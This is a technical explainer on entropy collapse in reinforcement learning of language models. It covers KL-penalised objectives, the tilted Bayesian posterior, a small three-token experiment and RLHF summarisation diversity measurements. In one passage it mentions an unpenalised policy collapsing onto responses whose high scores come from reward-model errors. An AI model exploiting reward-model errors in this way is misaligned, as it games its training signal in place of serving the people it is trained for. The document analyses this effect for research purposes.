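# Entropy collapse and diversity loss in reinforcement learning of language models: sharp selection or Bayesian reweighting?

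## What conditioning a model on reward predicts about diversity

Many large language models undergo reinforcement learning late in their training. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This tends to improve individual answers but reduce the variety among them. Researchers call this side effect diversity loss, mode collapse or entropy collapse, depending on what they measure. One influential account treats the procedure as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is evidence, and training moves the model towards the posterior. This account predicts how much variety should disappear and which part should remain, so experiments can test it.

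### Base models, policies and rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual kind of model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens before it (Korbak, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). To sample text from the model, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. For any fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a distribution over all possible outputs, and diversity is a property of this distribution.

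*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a network that has had only this training in predicting text a "base model". A base model continues documents of every sort, from news articles to forum arguments, so its samples vary too. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant out of it by prompting alone. They place sample dialogue before the user's question, which makes helpful replies the most probable continuations. Marks and colleagues point out that this is conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory, since the prompt selects the part of the network's distribution from which the replies come and leaves the network itself unchanged.

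Reinforcement learning changes the network itself. The model being trained is called the policy. In the Bayesian account, the base model is the model from which this training starts, even if it has already had some supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the outputs. *Know What You Know* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a verifier extracts the final answer and checks whether it is correct, but does not score the reasoning steps. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every derivation that ends in the right answer gets the same reward. Ties are therefore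 normal in RLVR, whereas a reward model seldom gives two outputs exactly the same score.

### Conditioning or search

Suppose a base model writes two acceptable proofs of a theorem, one three times as often as the other, along with many failed attempts. Conditioning the model on writing an acceptable proof removes only the failures and keeps the three-to-one ratio between the proofs. A search for the output with the greatest reward need not preserve that ratio. It may end with one proof and never produce the other again, and if one proof scores slightly higher, a successful search must end with that one.

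Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that RLHF yields a predictive model under some particular condition rather than, say, an agent. This matters to some safety researchers because, if the hypothesis holds, one can reason about the trained model by asking what the base model would predict under that condition. Hubinger and colleagues count mode collapse as evidence against the hypothesis, since it is a systematic departure from the base model that the Bayesian account does not allow for in the limit, and they take it as a hint that there may be other, more worrying departures. The collapse itself does not worry them much, and for a model meant to predict people, they even see some merit in a distribution that rarely includes things no human would say. Marks and colleagues defend a recent, related idea,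 that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the network learned to simulate in pre-training, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is.

People also disagree about whether the variety is worth keeping. In the comments on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one person objected that the optimal action is not random, that training should often converge to a deterministic policy, and that anyone who wants ten different samples should include diversity in the reward. Another replied that staying near the original data protects against bad feedback, which matters if people never become able to give good feedback on complex tasks. A third attributed the disagreement to different views of whether a language model is a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. The discussion does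 not settle whether training preserves the base model's proportions.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The standard measure of variety is entropy. For a distribution p over outputs y it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

which is zero when one output has all the probability and log n when n outputs are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Nobody can sum over all texts of a thousand tokens, so researchers track policy entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution along the policy's own samples. Entropy collapse is a fall of this average to near zero during training.

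*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) stresses that changes in entropy are highly uneven and that the average cannot distinguish several quite different cases. It proposes splitting entropy according to whether the outputs earned the reward. This split matters for the Bayesian question because a policy can lose entropy by dropping wrong answers or by dropping all but one of the right answers, and conditioning on reward predicts only the first.

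To compare two distributions, the field uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average, over samples from p, of how much more probable each sample is under p than under q, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. For a policy that should match a target distribution, reverse KL is KL(policy ‖ target). It is large when the policy puts probability where the target has very little, and infinite if the target has none there. Forward KL is KL(target ‖ policy), which is large when the policy gives very little probability to something the target covers.

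Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) restrict this rule to families of distributions too inflexible to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. In that case, minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. If the family is flexible enough to match the target and the optimisation succeeds, both directions produce the same two-peaked distribution.

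### Reward without a penalty

The simplest form of reinforcement learning maximises only the expected reward of the policy's samples. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that if one output has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output, because sampling anything else lowers the average. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two better-known problems, insufficient exploration and reward functions that don't fully capture human preferences. Solving both problems completely would not prevent collapse, since the optimal policy would still give only the one best reply.

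If several outputs share the highest reward, more than one policy is optimal. Dymetman (2026) works through the case of 0/1 rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 1, as does a policy that samples all correct answers in the base model's proportions, and so does any mixture of the two. Maximising reward therefore allows collapse but does not require it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that once all probability lies on correct outputs, the gradient is zero whatever the mixture, and the optimisation dynamics alone determine which mixture training reaches.

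A policy can lose diversity even when many different outputs receive the maximum reward. The forum version of Korbak and his co-authors' paper reproduces samples from a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Countless sentences contain "Paris", and repeating the word added no reward, yet the model converged to a policy of very low entropy that repeated it as often as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the narrowing can do further harm in RLHF, where an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses whose high scores come from errors in the reward model.

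### The tilted posterior

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write b(y) for the probability that the base model gives to output y, π(y) for the policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward, all for one fixed prompt. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − beta · KL(π ‖ b),

where E is the average over outputs sampled from the policy and beta, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. A small beta means a weak penalty. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), this one formula covers both RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in where r(y) comes from.

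A few lines of algebra give the optimum. Both terms of J are averages over the policy's samples, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −beta · E[ log π(y) − log b(y) − r(y)/beta ].

The last two terms inside the bracket are the logarithm of b(y) · exp(r(y)/beta), with the sign reversed. That product is positive for every output that the base model can produce, and dividing it by its sum over all outputs, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

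t(y) = b(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

Substituting Z · t(y) for the product gives

J(π) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(π ‖ t).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals t. So t is the unique best policy, and raising J is equivalent to reducing the reverse KL from the policy to t. The distribution t is the tilted posterior, which is the base model's probabilities tilted towards reward and normalised. The divergence from the policy to t, which training minimises, is easily confused with the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the base model.

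The name "posterior" comes from a reading that Korbak and colleagues give in their appendix. It assumes that beta is 1 and that the reward never exceeds zero. Then exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that output y is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of outputs conditioned on being acceptable is proportional to b(y) · exp(r(y)), which is the tilted posterior at beta = 1. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, the optimum is exactly the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues then use the policy to approximate this posterior, and the KL-penalised objective is the standard lower bound maximised in variational inference, a common method for approximating posteriors.

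For other values of beta, the evidence term is exp(r(y)) raised to the power 1/beta, which is what a Bayesian would compute after receiving the same piece of evidence 1/beta times. At beta = 0.001, that is a thousand times. A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues guessed that common practice works this way, comparing it to an update on a pretend dataset in which each training example occurs 50 times.

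The penalty can also be folded into the reward, so that the adjusted reward for a sample y is r(y) + beta · (log b(y) − log π(y)). The log b(y) term raises the reward for outputs that are probable under the base model. The −log π(y) term acts as an entropy bonus, because it lowers an answer's adjusted reward as the policy puts more probability on that answer. At the tilted posterior, every output has the same adjusted reward, so moving probability from one output to another gains nothing.

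All this concerns the optimum, which no one computes by listing every possible response. Training instead samples some responses, scores them and adjusts the parameters slightly, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges that the algorithms in use optimise surrogates for J rather than J itself. Korbak and colleagues see this gap as useful because it lets one ask whether a target describes the behaviour developers want separately from whether training comes near that target.

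### What happens to the odds

The normalising constant Z drops out when one divides the tilted probability of one output by that of another:

t(y₁) / t(y₂) = [ b(y₁) / b(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / beta ).

Suppose the two rewards are equal. The exponential is then 1, so the odds between the outputs are the base model's odds, whatever the value of beta. Under the Bayesian account, a weak penalty therefore does not explain collapse among equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that a correct answer the base model seldom gives also stays just as rare relative to the common correct answers, whatever the choice of beta. Even a perfectly conditioned model therefore keeps any imbalance in the base model's distribution over correct answers.

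When two outputs have different rewards, conditioning multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one over the other by exp(reward difference/beta). For a reward difference of 0.1, the factor is 1.1 at beta = 1 and 2.7 at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is about 10⁴³. Even a difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in a reward model, multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at that beta. The better-scoring output then takes practically all the probability unless the base model gave it an extremely low probability.

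At an intermediate value of beta, an output that is rarer under the base model but has a higher reward becomes as likely as a more common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with two good outcomes, one with reward 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, the other with reward 1.0 and a base log-probability of −5.95. By the odds rule, the two are equally likely when beta is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the optimised policy favoured the more common outcome at beta = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at beta = 0.10.

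How much diversity conditioning preserves depends on the rewards and beta. Overwhelming evidence can produce a sharp posterior, so a trained model's sharpness does not by itself refute the Bayesian account. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly because a bound limits how far the posterior can move from the base model at a given beta.

RLVR is the simplest case because the reward is either 0 or 1. The tilted posterior multiplies the odds of any correct output against any wrong one by exp(1/beta) and leaves the odds among correct outputs unchanged. As beta goes to zero, the probability of a wrong output also goes to zero, and the posterior approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on the output being correct. One could sample from it by running the base model and discarding wrong answers. Dymetman proves that, of all distributions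 that contain only correct outputs, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

When beta is very small but positive, J is still higher for the filtered model than for any other fully correct policy. When beta is exactly zero, all fully correct policies tie, as they do in any training without a penalty. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't select the filtered model, though it may look like the natural endpoint of lowering beta.

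### A prompt with three correct answers

In a small example, the base model gives three correct answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Wrong answers have the remaining 0.50 and count as a single output. The table compares the base model with four other policies and gives each one's KL divergence from the base model.

| Policy | A | B | C | Wrong | Entropy (nats) | KL cost (nats) |
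|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Tilted posterior, beta = 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Filtered model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Even split over correct answers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Collapse onto A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

Filtering doubles each correct answer's probability and keeps the proportions at 6 to 3 to 1. Total entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.90 nats, so conditioning predicts some loss of entropy. Entropy among the correct answers is 0.90 nats both before and after. The mild update at beta = 1 raises total entropy a little, but only because the example treats all wrong answers as one output, so probability shifts from one output to three. If the wrong answers were spread over many different texts, total entropy would fall. Entropy among the correct answers stays the same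 in either case, which makes it the better quantity to watch.

The filtered model's reverse KL to the base model is −log 0.50, or 0.69 nats. Dymetman gives the general formula as minus the logarithm of the base model's probability of being correct, which is the amount of information in the statement "this answer was correct". A policy that collapses onto A has the same perfect score but a reverse KL to the base model of −log 0.30, or 1.20 nats. The excess of 0.51 nats measures its departure from conditioning. It equals −log 0.60, the information in the further statement "and the answer was A", for which the verifier supplied no evidence. In general, the reverse KL from any fully correct policy to the base model is the filtered model's value plus the reverse KL from that policy to the filtered model, so the excess is zero for the filtered model and positive for every other fully correct policy.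 An even split over A, B and C has an excess of 0.24 nats because it departs from the Bayesian prediction in the other direction, towards more variety.

How far the collapsed policy is from the filtered model depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL is 0.51 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy gives B and C zero probability.

Suppose the scores differ slightly, as a reward model's would, with a reward of 1.1 for C and 1.0 for A. The base odds of 6 to 1 in favour of A become 5.4 to 1 at beta = 1 and about 2.2 to 1 at beta = 0.1. A and C are equally likely at a beta of about 0.056. At beta = 0.001, the tilted posterior almost always gives C, although the base model produced it only once in twenty samples. The policy then has nearly zero entropy while still matching the Bayesian formula exactly.

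When the rewards in the example are equal again, J can be only slightly higher for the filtered model than for collapse onto A. The difference is beta times the excess. At beta = 0.001 this is about 0.0005, as much as a policy would lose by answering wrongly once in two thousand samples. The optimum is unambiguous, but a small imperfection in training could easily outweigh the difference.

### Three causes of mode-seeking

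Mode-seeking means concentration on a few high-probability outputs, and a trained model can show it for three different reasons.

When rewards are unequal and beta is small, the tilted posterior that training targets can itself concentrate on one or a few outputs. Collapse is then, as GX-Chen and colleagues put it, a natural consequence of solving the problem correctly.

When the family of available policies is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the target, minimising reverse KL can produce a policy that covers only a narrow part of a broad target. Dymetman argues that a smaller beta strengthens this tendency.

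The update rule may add its own bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes an idealised policy, trained without a penalty, in which the average update widens the probability gaps between equally rewarded answers until the most probable one displaces the rest. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that the noise of small training batches can make a policy drift among correct solutions until it produces only a few of them.

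## A model small enough to solve exactly

A real language model has too many possible outputs to list, so it is hard to check whether training brings the model to the tilted posterior. Dymetman built a model with only 27 possible outputs, for which a computer can evaluate J, its gradient and every distance between distributions exactly. The experiment has no sampling noise or reward errors. If the model loses more diversity than conditioning would remove, the cause must be either a limit on what the policy can represent or the path the optimisation takes.

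### Three tokens

The vocabulary consists of 0, 1 and 2, and every output has three tokens. The verifier accepts an output if its first and last tokens are equal, so nine sequences are valid. The base model picks each token with mildly uneven random probabilities that depend on all the tokens before it, and about 35% of its outputs are valid. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token can depend only on the token just before it, so the first token can influence the third only through the second.

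In the filtered model (the base model conditioned on validity), the last token depends on the first even when the middle token is known. If the middle token is 1, the filtered model ends with 0 when it began with 0 and with 2 when it began with 2. A bigram policy must use the same probabilities in both cases, so it is misspecified. It can still produce only valid sequences if it pairs each middle token with a single outer token, but then it can produce at most three different sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. Its entropy is then at most log 3, or 1.10 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

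Dymetman started the policy from the base model and ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on J for each of many values of beta. The table lists the results in order of increasing 1/beta, so the penalty weakens from top to bottom.

| 1/beta | Policy entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
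| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As 1/beta rises, validity approaches 1 and entropy falls from about 3.1 to 0.04. At 1/beta = 5, three sequences have 97% of the probability, and from 10 up, a single sequence has nearly all of it. The policy at 1/beta = 5 gives very little probability to the six valid sequences that together have about 49% under the filtered model.

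A sharp target cannot explain this, since the tilted posterior keeps the base model's odds among valid sequences. At 1/beta = 5, it puts about 99% of its probability on valid sequences and has an entropy of about 2.1 nats, nearly twice the policy's.

Dymetman also measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The base model's distance from the filtered model equals its share of invalid outputs, about 0.65. The policy's distance falls at first as it produces fewer invalid outputs, then rises as it concentrates its probability on fewer outputs, and ends near 0.67. By this measure, the trained policy is no closer to the filtered model than the base model was, although a direct search found a bigram policy at a distance of 0.37.

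The pattern held for eight randomly generated base models. At 1/beta = 50, mean validity was 0.996 and mean total variation distance was 0.70. Mean entropy was 0.23 nats with a standard deviation of 0.27, which suggests that some runs kept more than one sequence.

### Why a small beta favours few answers

J is validity minus beta times the KL divergence from the base model. Dividing by beta shows that policy 2 has a higher J than policy 1 when

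(validity₂ − validity₁) / beta > KL(policy₂ ‖ b) − KL(policy₁ ‖ b).

The right-hand side does not depend on beta, while the left-hand side grows without limit as beta shrinks. At beta = 0.001, one extra percentage point of validity offsets 10 nats of divergence from the base model.

Dymetman illustrates the effect with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy puts 93% of its probability on valid outputs and is very close to the filtered model, at a total variation distance of 0.07. Another puts 98% on valid outputs, but 88% on a single one, and its distance is 0.54. The second policy has the higher J when 1/beta exceeds about 16.

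The filtered model would win any such comparison at a small enough beta, but the policy family may not contain it. A policy that gives one valid sequence is always available because it only needs a high probability for one token at each position, whereas reproducing the filtered model requires the right probabilities at every branching point. Dymetman therefore expects a weak penalty to push misspecified policies towards a few memorised outputs, but calls this a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

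Any standard language model gives even invalid sequences some probability, so the reverse KL from the policy to the filtered model is infinite, and minimising it directly does not avoid the problem. The forward KL from the filtered model to the policy is finite, so it can serve as an objective.

The bigram policy that minimises forward KL reduces it to about 1.0 nat, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy, but only 39% of its outputs are valid, compared with 35% for the base model. Validity stays low because the policy matches how often each third token follows each second token in the filtered model, and these averages give little information about whether the third token matches the first. The policy with the smallest total variation distance is a compromise. Its forward KL is about 2.3 nats, and its distance of 0.37 means that at most 37% of its outputs are invalid. Dymetman is right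 that ordinary KL-penalised training ends further from the filtered model than either alternative, but a developer who mainly wants correct answers would still not choose the policy that minimises forward KL, because most of its outputs are invalid.

Much of the diversity loss in this experiment also brings very little gain in validity. Dymetman recommends choosing the desired validity and calculating beta from it, because the same beta produces different validity for different base models. A target validity of 90% requires a beta of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. For the three-token base model, 1/beta = 5 already makes the tilted posterior 98.8% valid. Raising 1/beta to 10 adds about 1.2 percentage points to the posterior's validity, while the policy loses two of its three remaining sequences.

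That last loss, which leaves only one sequence, is a failure to find the best bigram policy, not a result of misspecification. A bigram policy can hold 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions with no invalid outputs. The filtered model gives these three about 51% of its probability, and 000 alone about 33%. With the three in their base proportions, the policy's reverse KL to the filtered model is −log 0.51, or 0.67 nats, against 1.11 nats for 000 alone. Both policies are fully valid, so J is higher for the three-sequence policy at every positive beta. At 1/beta = 5, before this loss, the trained policy keeps roughly the base proportions, since 000 has about 65% of the three sequences' total probability in both the trained policy and the base model.

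### A policy that can represent the target

Dymetman ran a control in which the third token could depend on both earlier tokens. This policy can represent the filtered model and every tilted posterior, which removes misspecification. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when 1/beta was large. Dymetman attributes this to a steep reward gradient early in training, which pushes the policy towards a single sequence before it can get near the filtered model. A warm start, which begins from the solution for a moderate beta, substantially reduced the collapse. Dymetman gives no figures for the control and does not pursue it further.

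The collapsed policy in the control must lie in a region where J is almost flat. It cannot be a local optimum, because when a policy can represent every distribution over the outputs, the only stationary point of J is the tilted posterior. In a softmax model, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to that token's probability, so a sequence whose probability has fallen almost to zero gets almost no gradient to raise it again. The reward is equal for all valid sequences, so only the penalty, which has weight beta, favours spreading out again. At 1/beta = 100, J differs by about 0.011 between the filtered model and a policy that always gives 000.

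The warm start works on the same principle. At a moderate beta, the penalty keeps the valid sequences near their base odds while the invalid ones disappear. By the time beta falls, the policy is almost fully valid, so little of the steep reward gradient remains. Two runs with the same objective and policy family can therefore end with very different diversity.

This weakens an argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which derives the tilted posterior for a generator trained with a KL penalty, notes that this posterior gives every action a non-zero probability, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. The derivation is correct for the optimum, but Dymetman's control shows that training may stop far from it. Even at the optimum, an action's probability can be non-zero but far too small to produce a single sample.

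*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward term itself and treats the KL penalty as something that counteracts it but needs careful tuning. This explanation fits the control, where the reward gradient causes the collapse and a weak penalty does not reverse it. It fits the optimum less well, because even a tiny penalty favours the filtered proportions there.

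### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

Dymetman attributes the bigram collapse to the reverse-KL structure of the standard objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the broader claim that reverse KL causes mode collapse through mode-seeking and that forward KL is the ideal remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this as a general explanation, arguing that whether a policy covers several good answers depends mainly on beta, the rewards and the base probabilities.

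In their first demonstration, the textbook rule holds for a Gaussian, a bell curve too inflexible to match its target. A categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, comes close to the whole target within about 400 steps under either direction. Dymetman's bigram policy, like the Gaussian, cannot match its target, so the two results agree about misspecified families.

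They also agree about the optimum in the control, but disagree about how often training reaches it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained categorical distributions over 100 tokens for 3,000 steps, using batches of 32 samples. In one run with two groups of equally rewarded tokens, the base distribution favoured one group by 15 to 1. The trained policy kept that ratio, as conditioning predicts, whereas Dymetman's control did not.

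Differences in set-up may explain the contrast. GX-Chen and colleagues started from a uniform distribution rather than the base distribution, so common tokens did not begin with higher probabilities. They also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps and can keep making progress where plain gradient ascent nearly stops. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Success with 100 separate probabilities is also weak evidence about language models. When the same researchers trained a language model on a task with two equally correct answers, it collapsed in nearly every run.

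In other simulations, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the actions slightly different rewards. With a small beta, the target itself was concentrated on the highest-reward action, and the policy collapsed onto it, as the odds formula predicts. A larger beta spread the policy over more of the good actions but also left more probability on bad ones. When the target lacks variety, changing the direction in which the policy is fitted to it cannot restore that variety.

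*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to strategies rather than single outputs. If the best strategy has base probability p and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, the optimum gives it a probability of at least

p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−Δ/beta)).

For p = 0.05, Δ = 0.1 and beta = 0.01, this is already 99.9%.

Such a sharp preference between strategies can arise even when individual outputs earn only 0 or 1. Suppose a base model uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 80%. The filtered model discards failed attempts, so it uses the strategies in the ratio 9 to 8. If a policy can change how often it uses each strategy but not how often each one succeeds, the optimal policy weights each strategy by exp(success rate/beta). At beta = 0.01, that makes the better strategy about 22,000 times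 as likely. The restriction on the policy alone causes this sharp preference, since the filtered model uses both strategies almost equally often.

The direction of the penalty is a separate matter from the direction of the fit. Some methods replace KL(π ‖ b) in the objective with KL(b ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not amount to minimising a forward KL towards any fixed target, except in trivial cases. When the highest reward is within the base model's reach, the optimum becomes

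f(y) = beta · b(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep their base odds. The treatment of wrong answers does change. If the base model is right half the time and beta is 0.1, this optimum leaves about 5% of the probability on wrong answers, whereas the tilted posterior leaves about 0.005%.

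The version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a more cautious abstract than the 2025 preprint. GX-Chen and colleagues now call the penalty's role "more nuanced", since it determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. They still say that both directions of the penalty tend to specify concentrated targets in common settings. When rewards are equal, this holds only if the base model already strongly favours one correct answer. It does not hold for the three-token model, whose filtered distribution has an entropy of 2.0 nats out of a possible 2.2.

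The textbook rule can even fail in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a policy with one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. Reverse KL can move the new peak towards the target without changing the old one, while forward KL spreads the policy to cover the target and takes probability from the old peak.

### Are real transformers misspecified?

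A transformer has billions of parameters and can attend to its first token when it writes its last, so it would have no trouble with Dymetman's verifier. The relevant question is whether it can represent the filtered model for the verifiers that developers use. To do so, it must multiply the base model's probability for each next token by

V(text so far + token) / V(text so far),

where V is the chance that the base model would complete the text to a valid output. On a mathematics problem, this means knowing at every step how likely each line of reasoning is to end in the right answer. Checking a finished answer can be easy when predicting success is very hard.

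*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, if P ≠ NP (the standard assumption that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve), there are simple verifiers whose filtered models cannot be matched by any efficient autoregressive model, meaning one that writes token by token, as transformers do. *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019) gives an earlier example, using binary strings that satisfy a cryptographic condition. These constructions prove that bad cases exist, but their verifiers were chosen to be difficult. Dymetman adds that researchers suspect the same problem even when the verifier only checks whether a text contains a certain word, though this is a suspicion rather than a proof.

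*Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (2022) provides evidence on the other side. It studied the Curie-Weiss model, a standard model of magnetism in which many small magnets tend to line up either all one way or all the other, giving a distribution with two well-separated peaks. When the number of magnets is large, a single autoregressive model can represent this distribution almost perfectly, because the first variable determines the peak and the rest follow from it. A language model could likewise represent several distinct solutions, with its early tokens determining which one it produces. The study fitted its model by maximum likelihood, which corresponds to forward KL, so it shows what autoregressive models can represent but not whether reinforcement learning would find that representation.

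Forward KL also has problems when the model family is misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the error of ordinary next-token training, relative to the best model in the family, can grow in proportion to sequence length, and that only a different kind of training can do better. Minimising forward KL to the filtered model is next-token training on the filtered model's samples, so it can have the same problem.

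In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing guarantees for KL-penalised reinforcement learning require the model family to contain the truth, and they derive guarantees with an extra term for misspecification. The size of that term for a large language model has to be measured. Dymetman calls misspecification the typical practical regime, and GX-Chen and colleagues list foundation models among the flexible families, but neither paper measures how closely a transformer can match its own filtered model.

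## Less varied summaries after training on human preferences

Unlike the 27 outputs of Dymetman's model, the summaries a language model might write of a Reddit post are too numerous to list, so researchers draw samples and measure how much they differ. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) did this systematically for each stage of RLHF. Earlier studies had found less varied output after RLHF, but only in particular settings and with one simple word-overlap score.

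The main experiments use LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. Kirk and colleagues first trained the model on these summaries with supervised fine-tuning. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Finally, they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) to train the supervised model against the reward model, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The supervised model is the base model in the Bayesian account.

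Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. This method draws n summaries from the supervised model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. They used n = 16 for LLaMA. They repeated the experiments with OPT, an older Meta family, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, using n = 64.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

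Kirk and colleagues measured diversity within a prompt by drawing 16 summaries of the same post, scoring how much they differed, and averaging the scores over 500 posts. They measured diversity across prompts by taking one summary of each post and scoring how much those 500 summaries differed. A model that always writes the same summary of a given post, but a different one for each post, has no diversity within prompts but plenty across them.

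They scored each set of summaries in three ways. The first counts distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second uses the network Sentence-BERT to turn each text into a vector, then subtracts the average similarity of the vectors from 1. The third uses a network trained to recognise logical relations, and is higher when sentences contradict each other and lower when they imply each other.

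For LLaMA, diversity within prompts was much lower after RLHF on the first two measures, but not meaningfully different on the logical measure. The gap across prompts was small, but Kirk and colleagues consider it the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can make a model's outputs more similar whatever the prompt. The table gives the scores for the largest OPT model.

| Measure | Within a prompt: supervised | Within a prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: supervised | Across prompts: RLHF | Across prompts: best-of-64 |
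|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word runs | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logical relations | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, on the first measure. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it wrote practically the same summary every time for a given post. Its summaries of different posts, however, were as varied as the supervised model's. The smallest OPT model did lose variety across prompts, with its Sentence-BERT score falling from 0.73 before RLHF to 0.63 after.

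Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity on a second task, instruction following. They suspect that their measures explain this result, because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence. The answers in this task were longer, and RLHF tends to lengthen them further. The main finding is therefore based on summaries.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n uses the same reward model as RLHF but can only choose among samples from the supervised model. How far this selection can move the distribution is easy to calculate. Suppose no two outputs have the same reward, and let u be the fraction of the supervised model's samples that score below a given output. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a u below some value v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability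 of an output by n · uⁿ⁻¹, and its KL divergence from the supervised model is the average logarithm of this factor:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.17 nats at n = 64. The calculation treats u as continuous, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the same expression is an upper bound for discrete outputs such as text.

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-16 cannot make any summary more than 16 times as likely. If two outputs have equal rewards and the program breaks ties at random, their relative odds don't change, just as in the tilted posterior. Training that removes much more variety than best-of-n must therefore do something other than mild selection, though it may still condition on very strong evidence.

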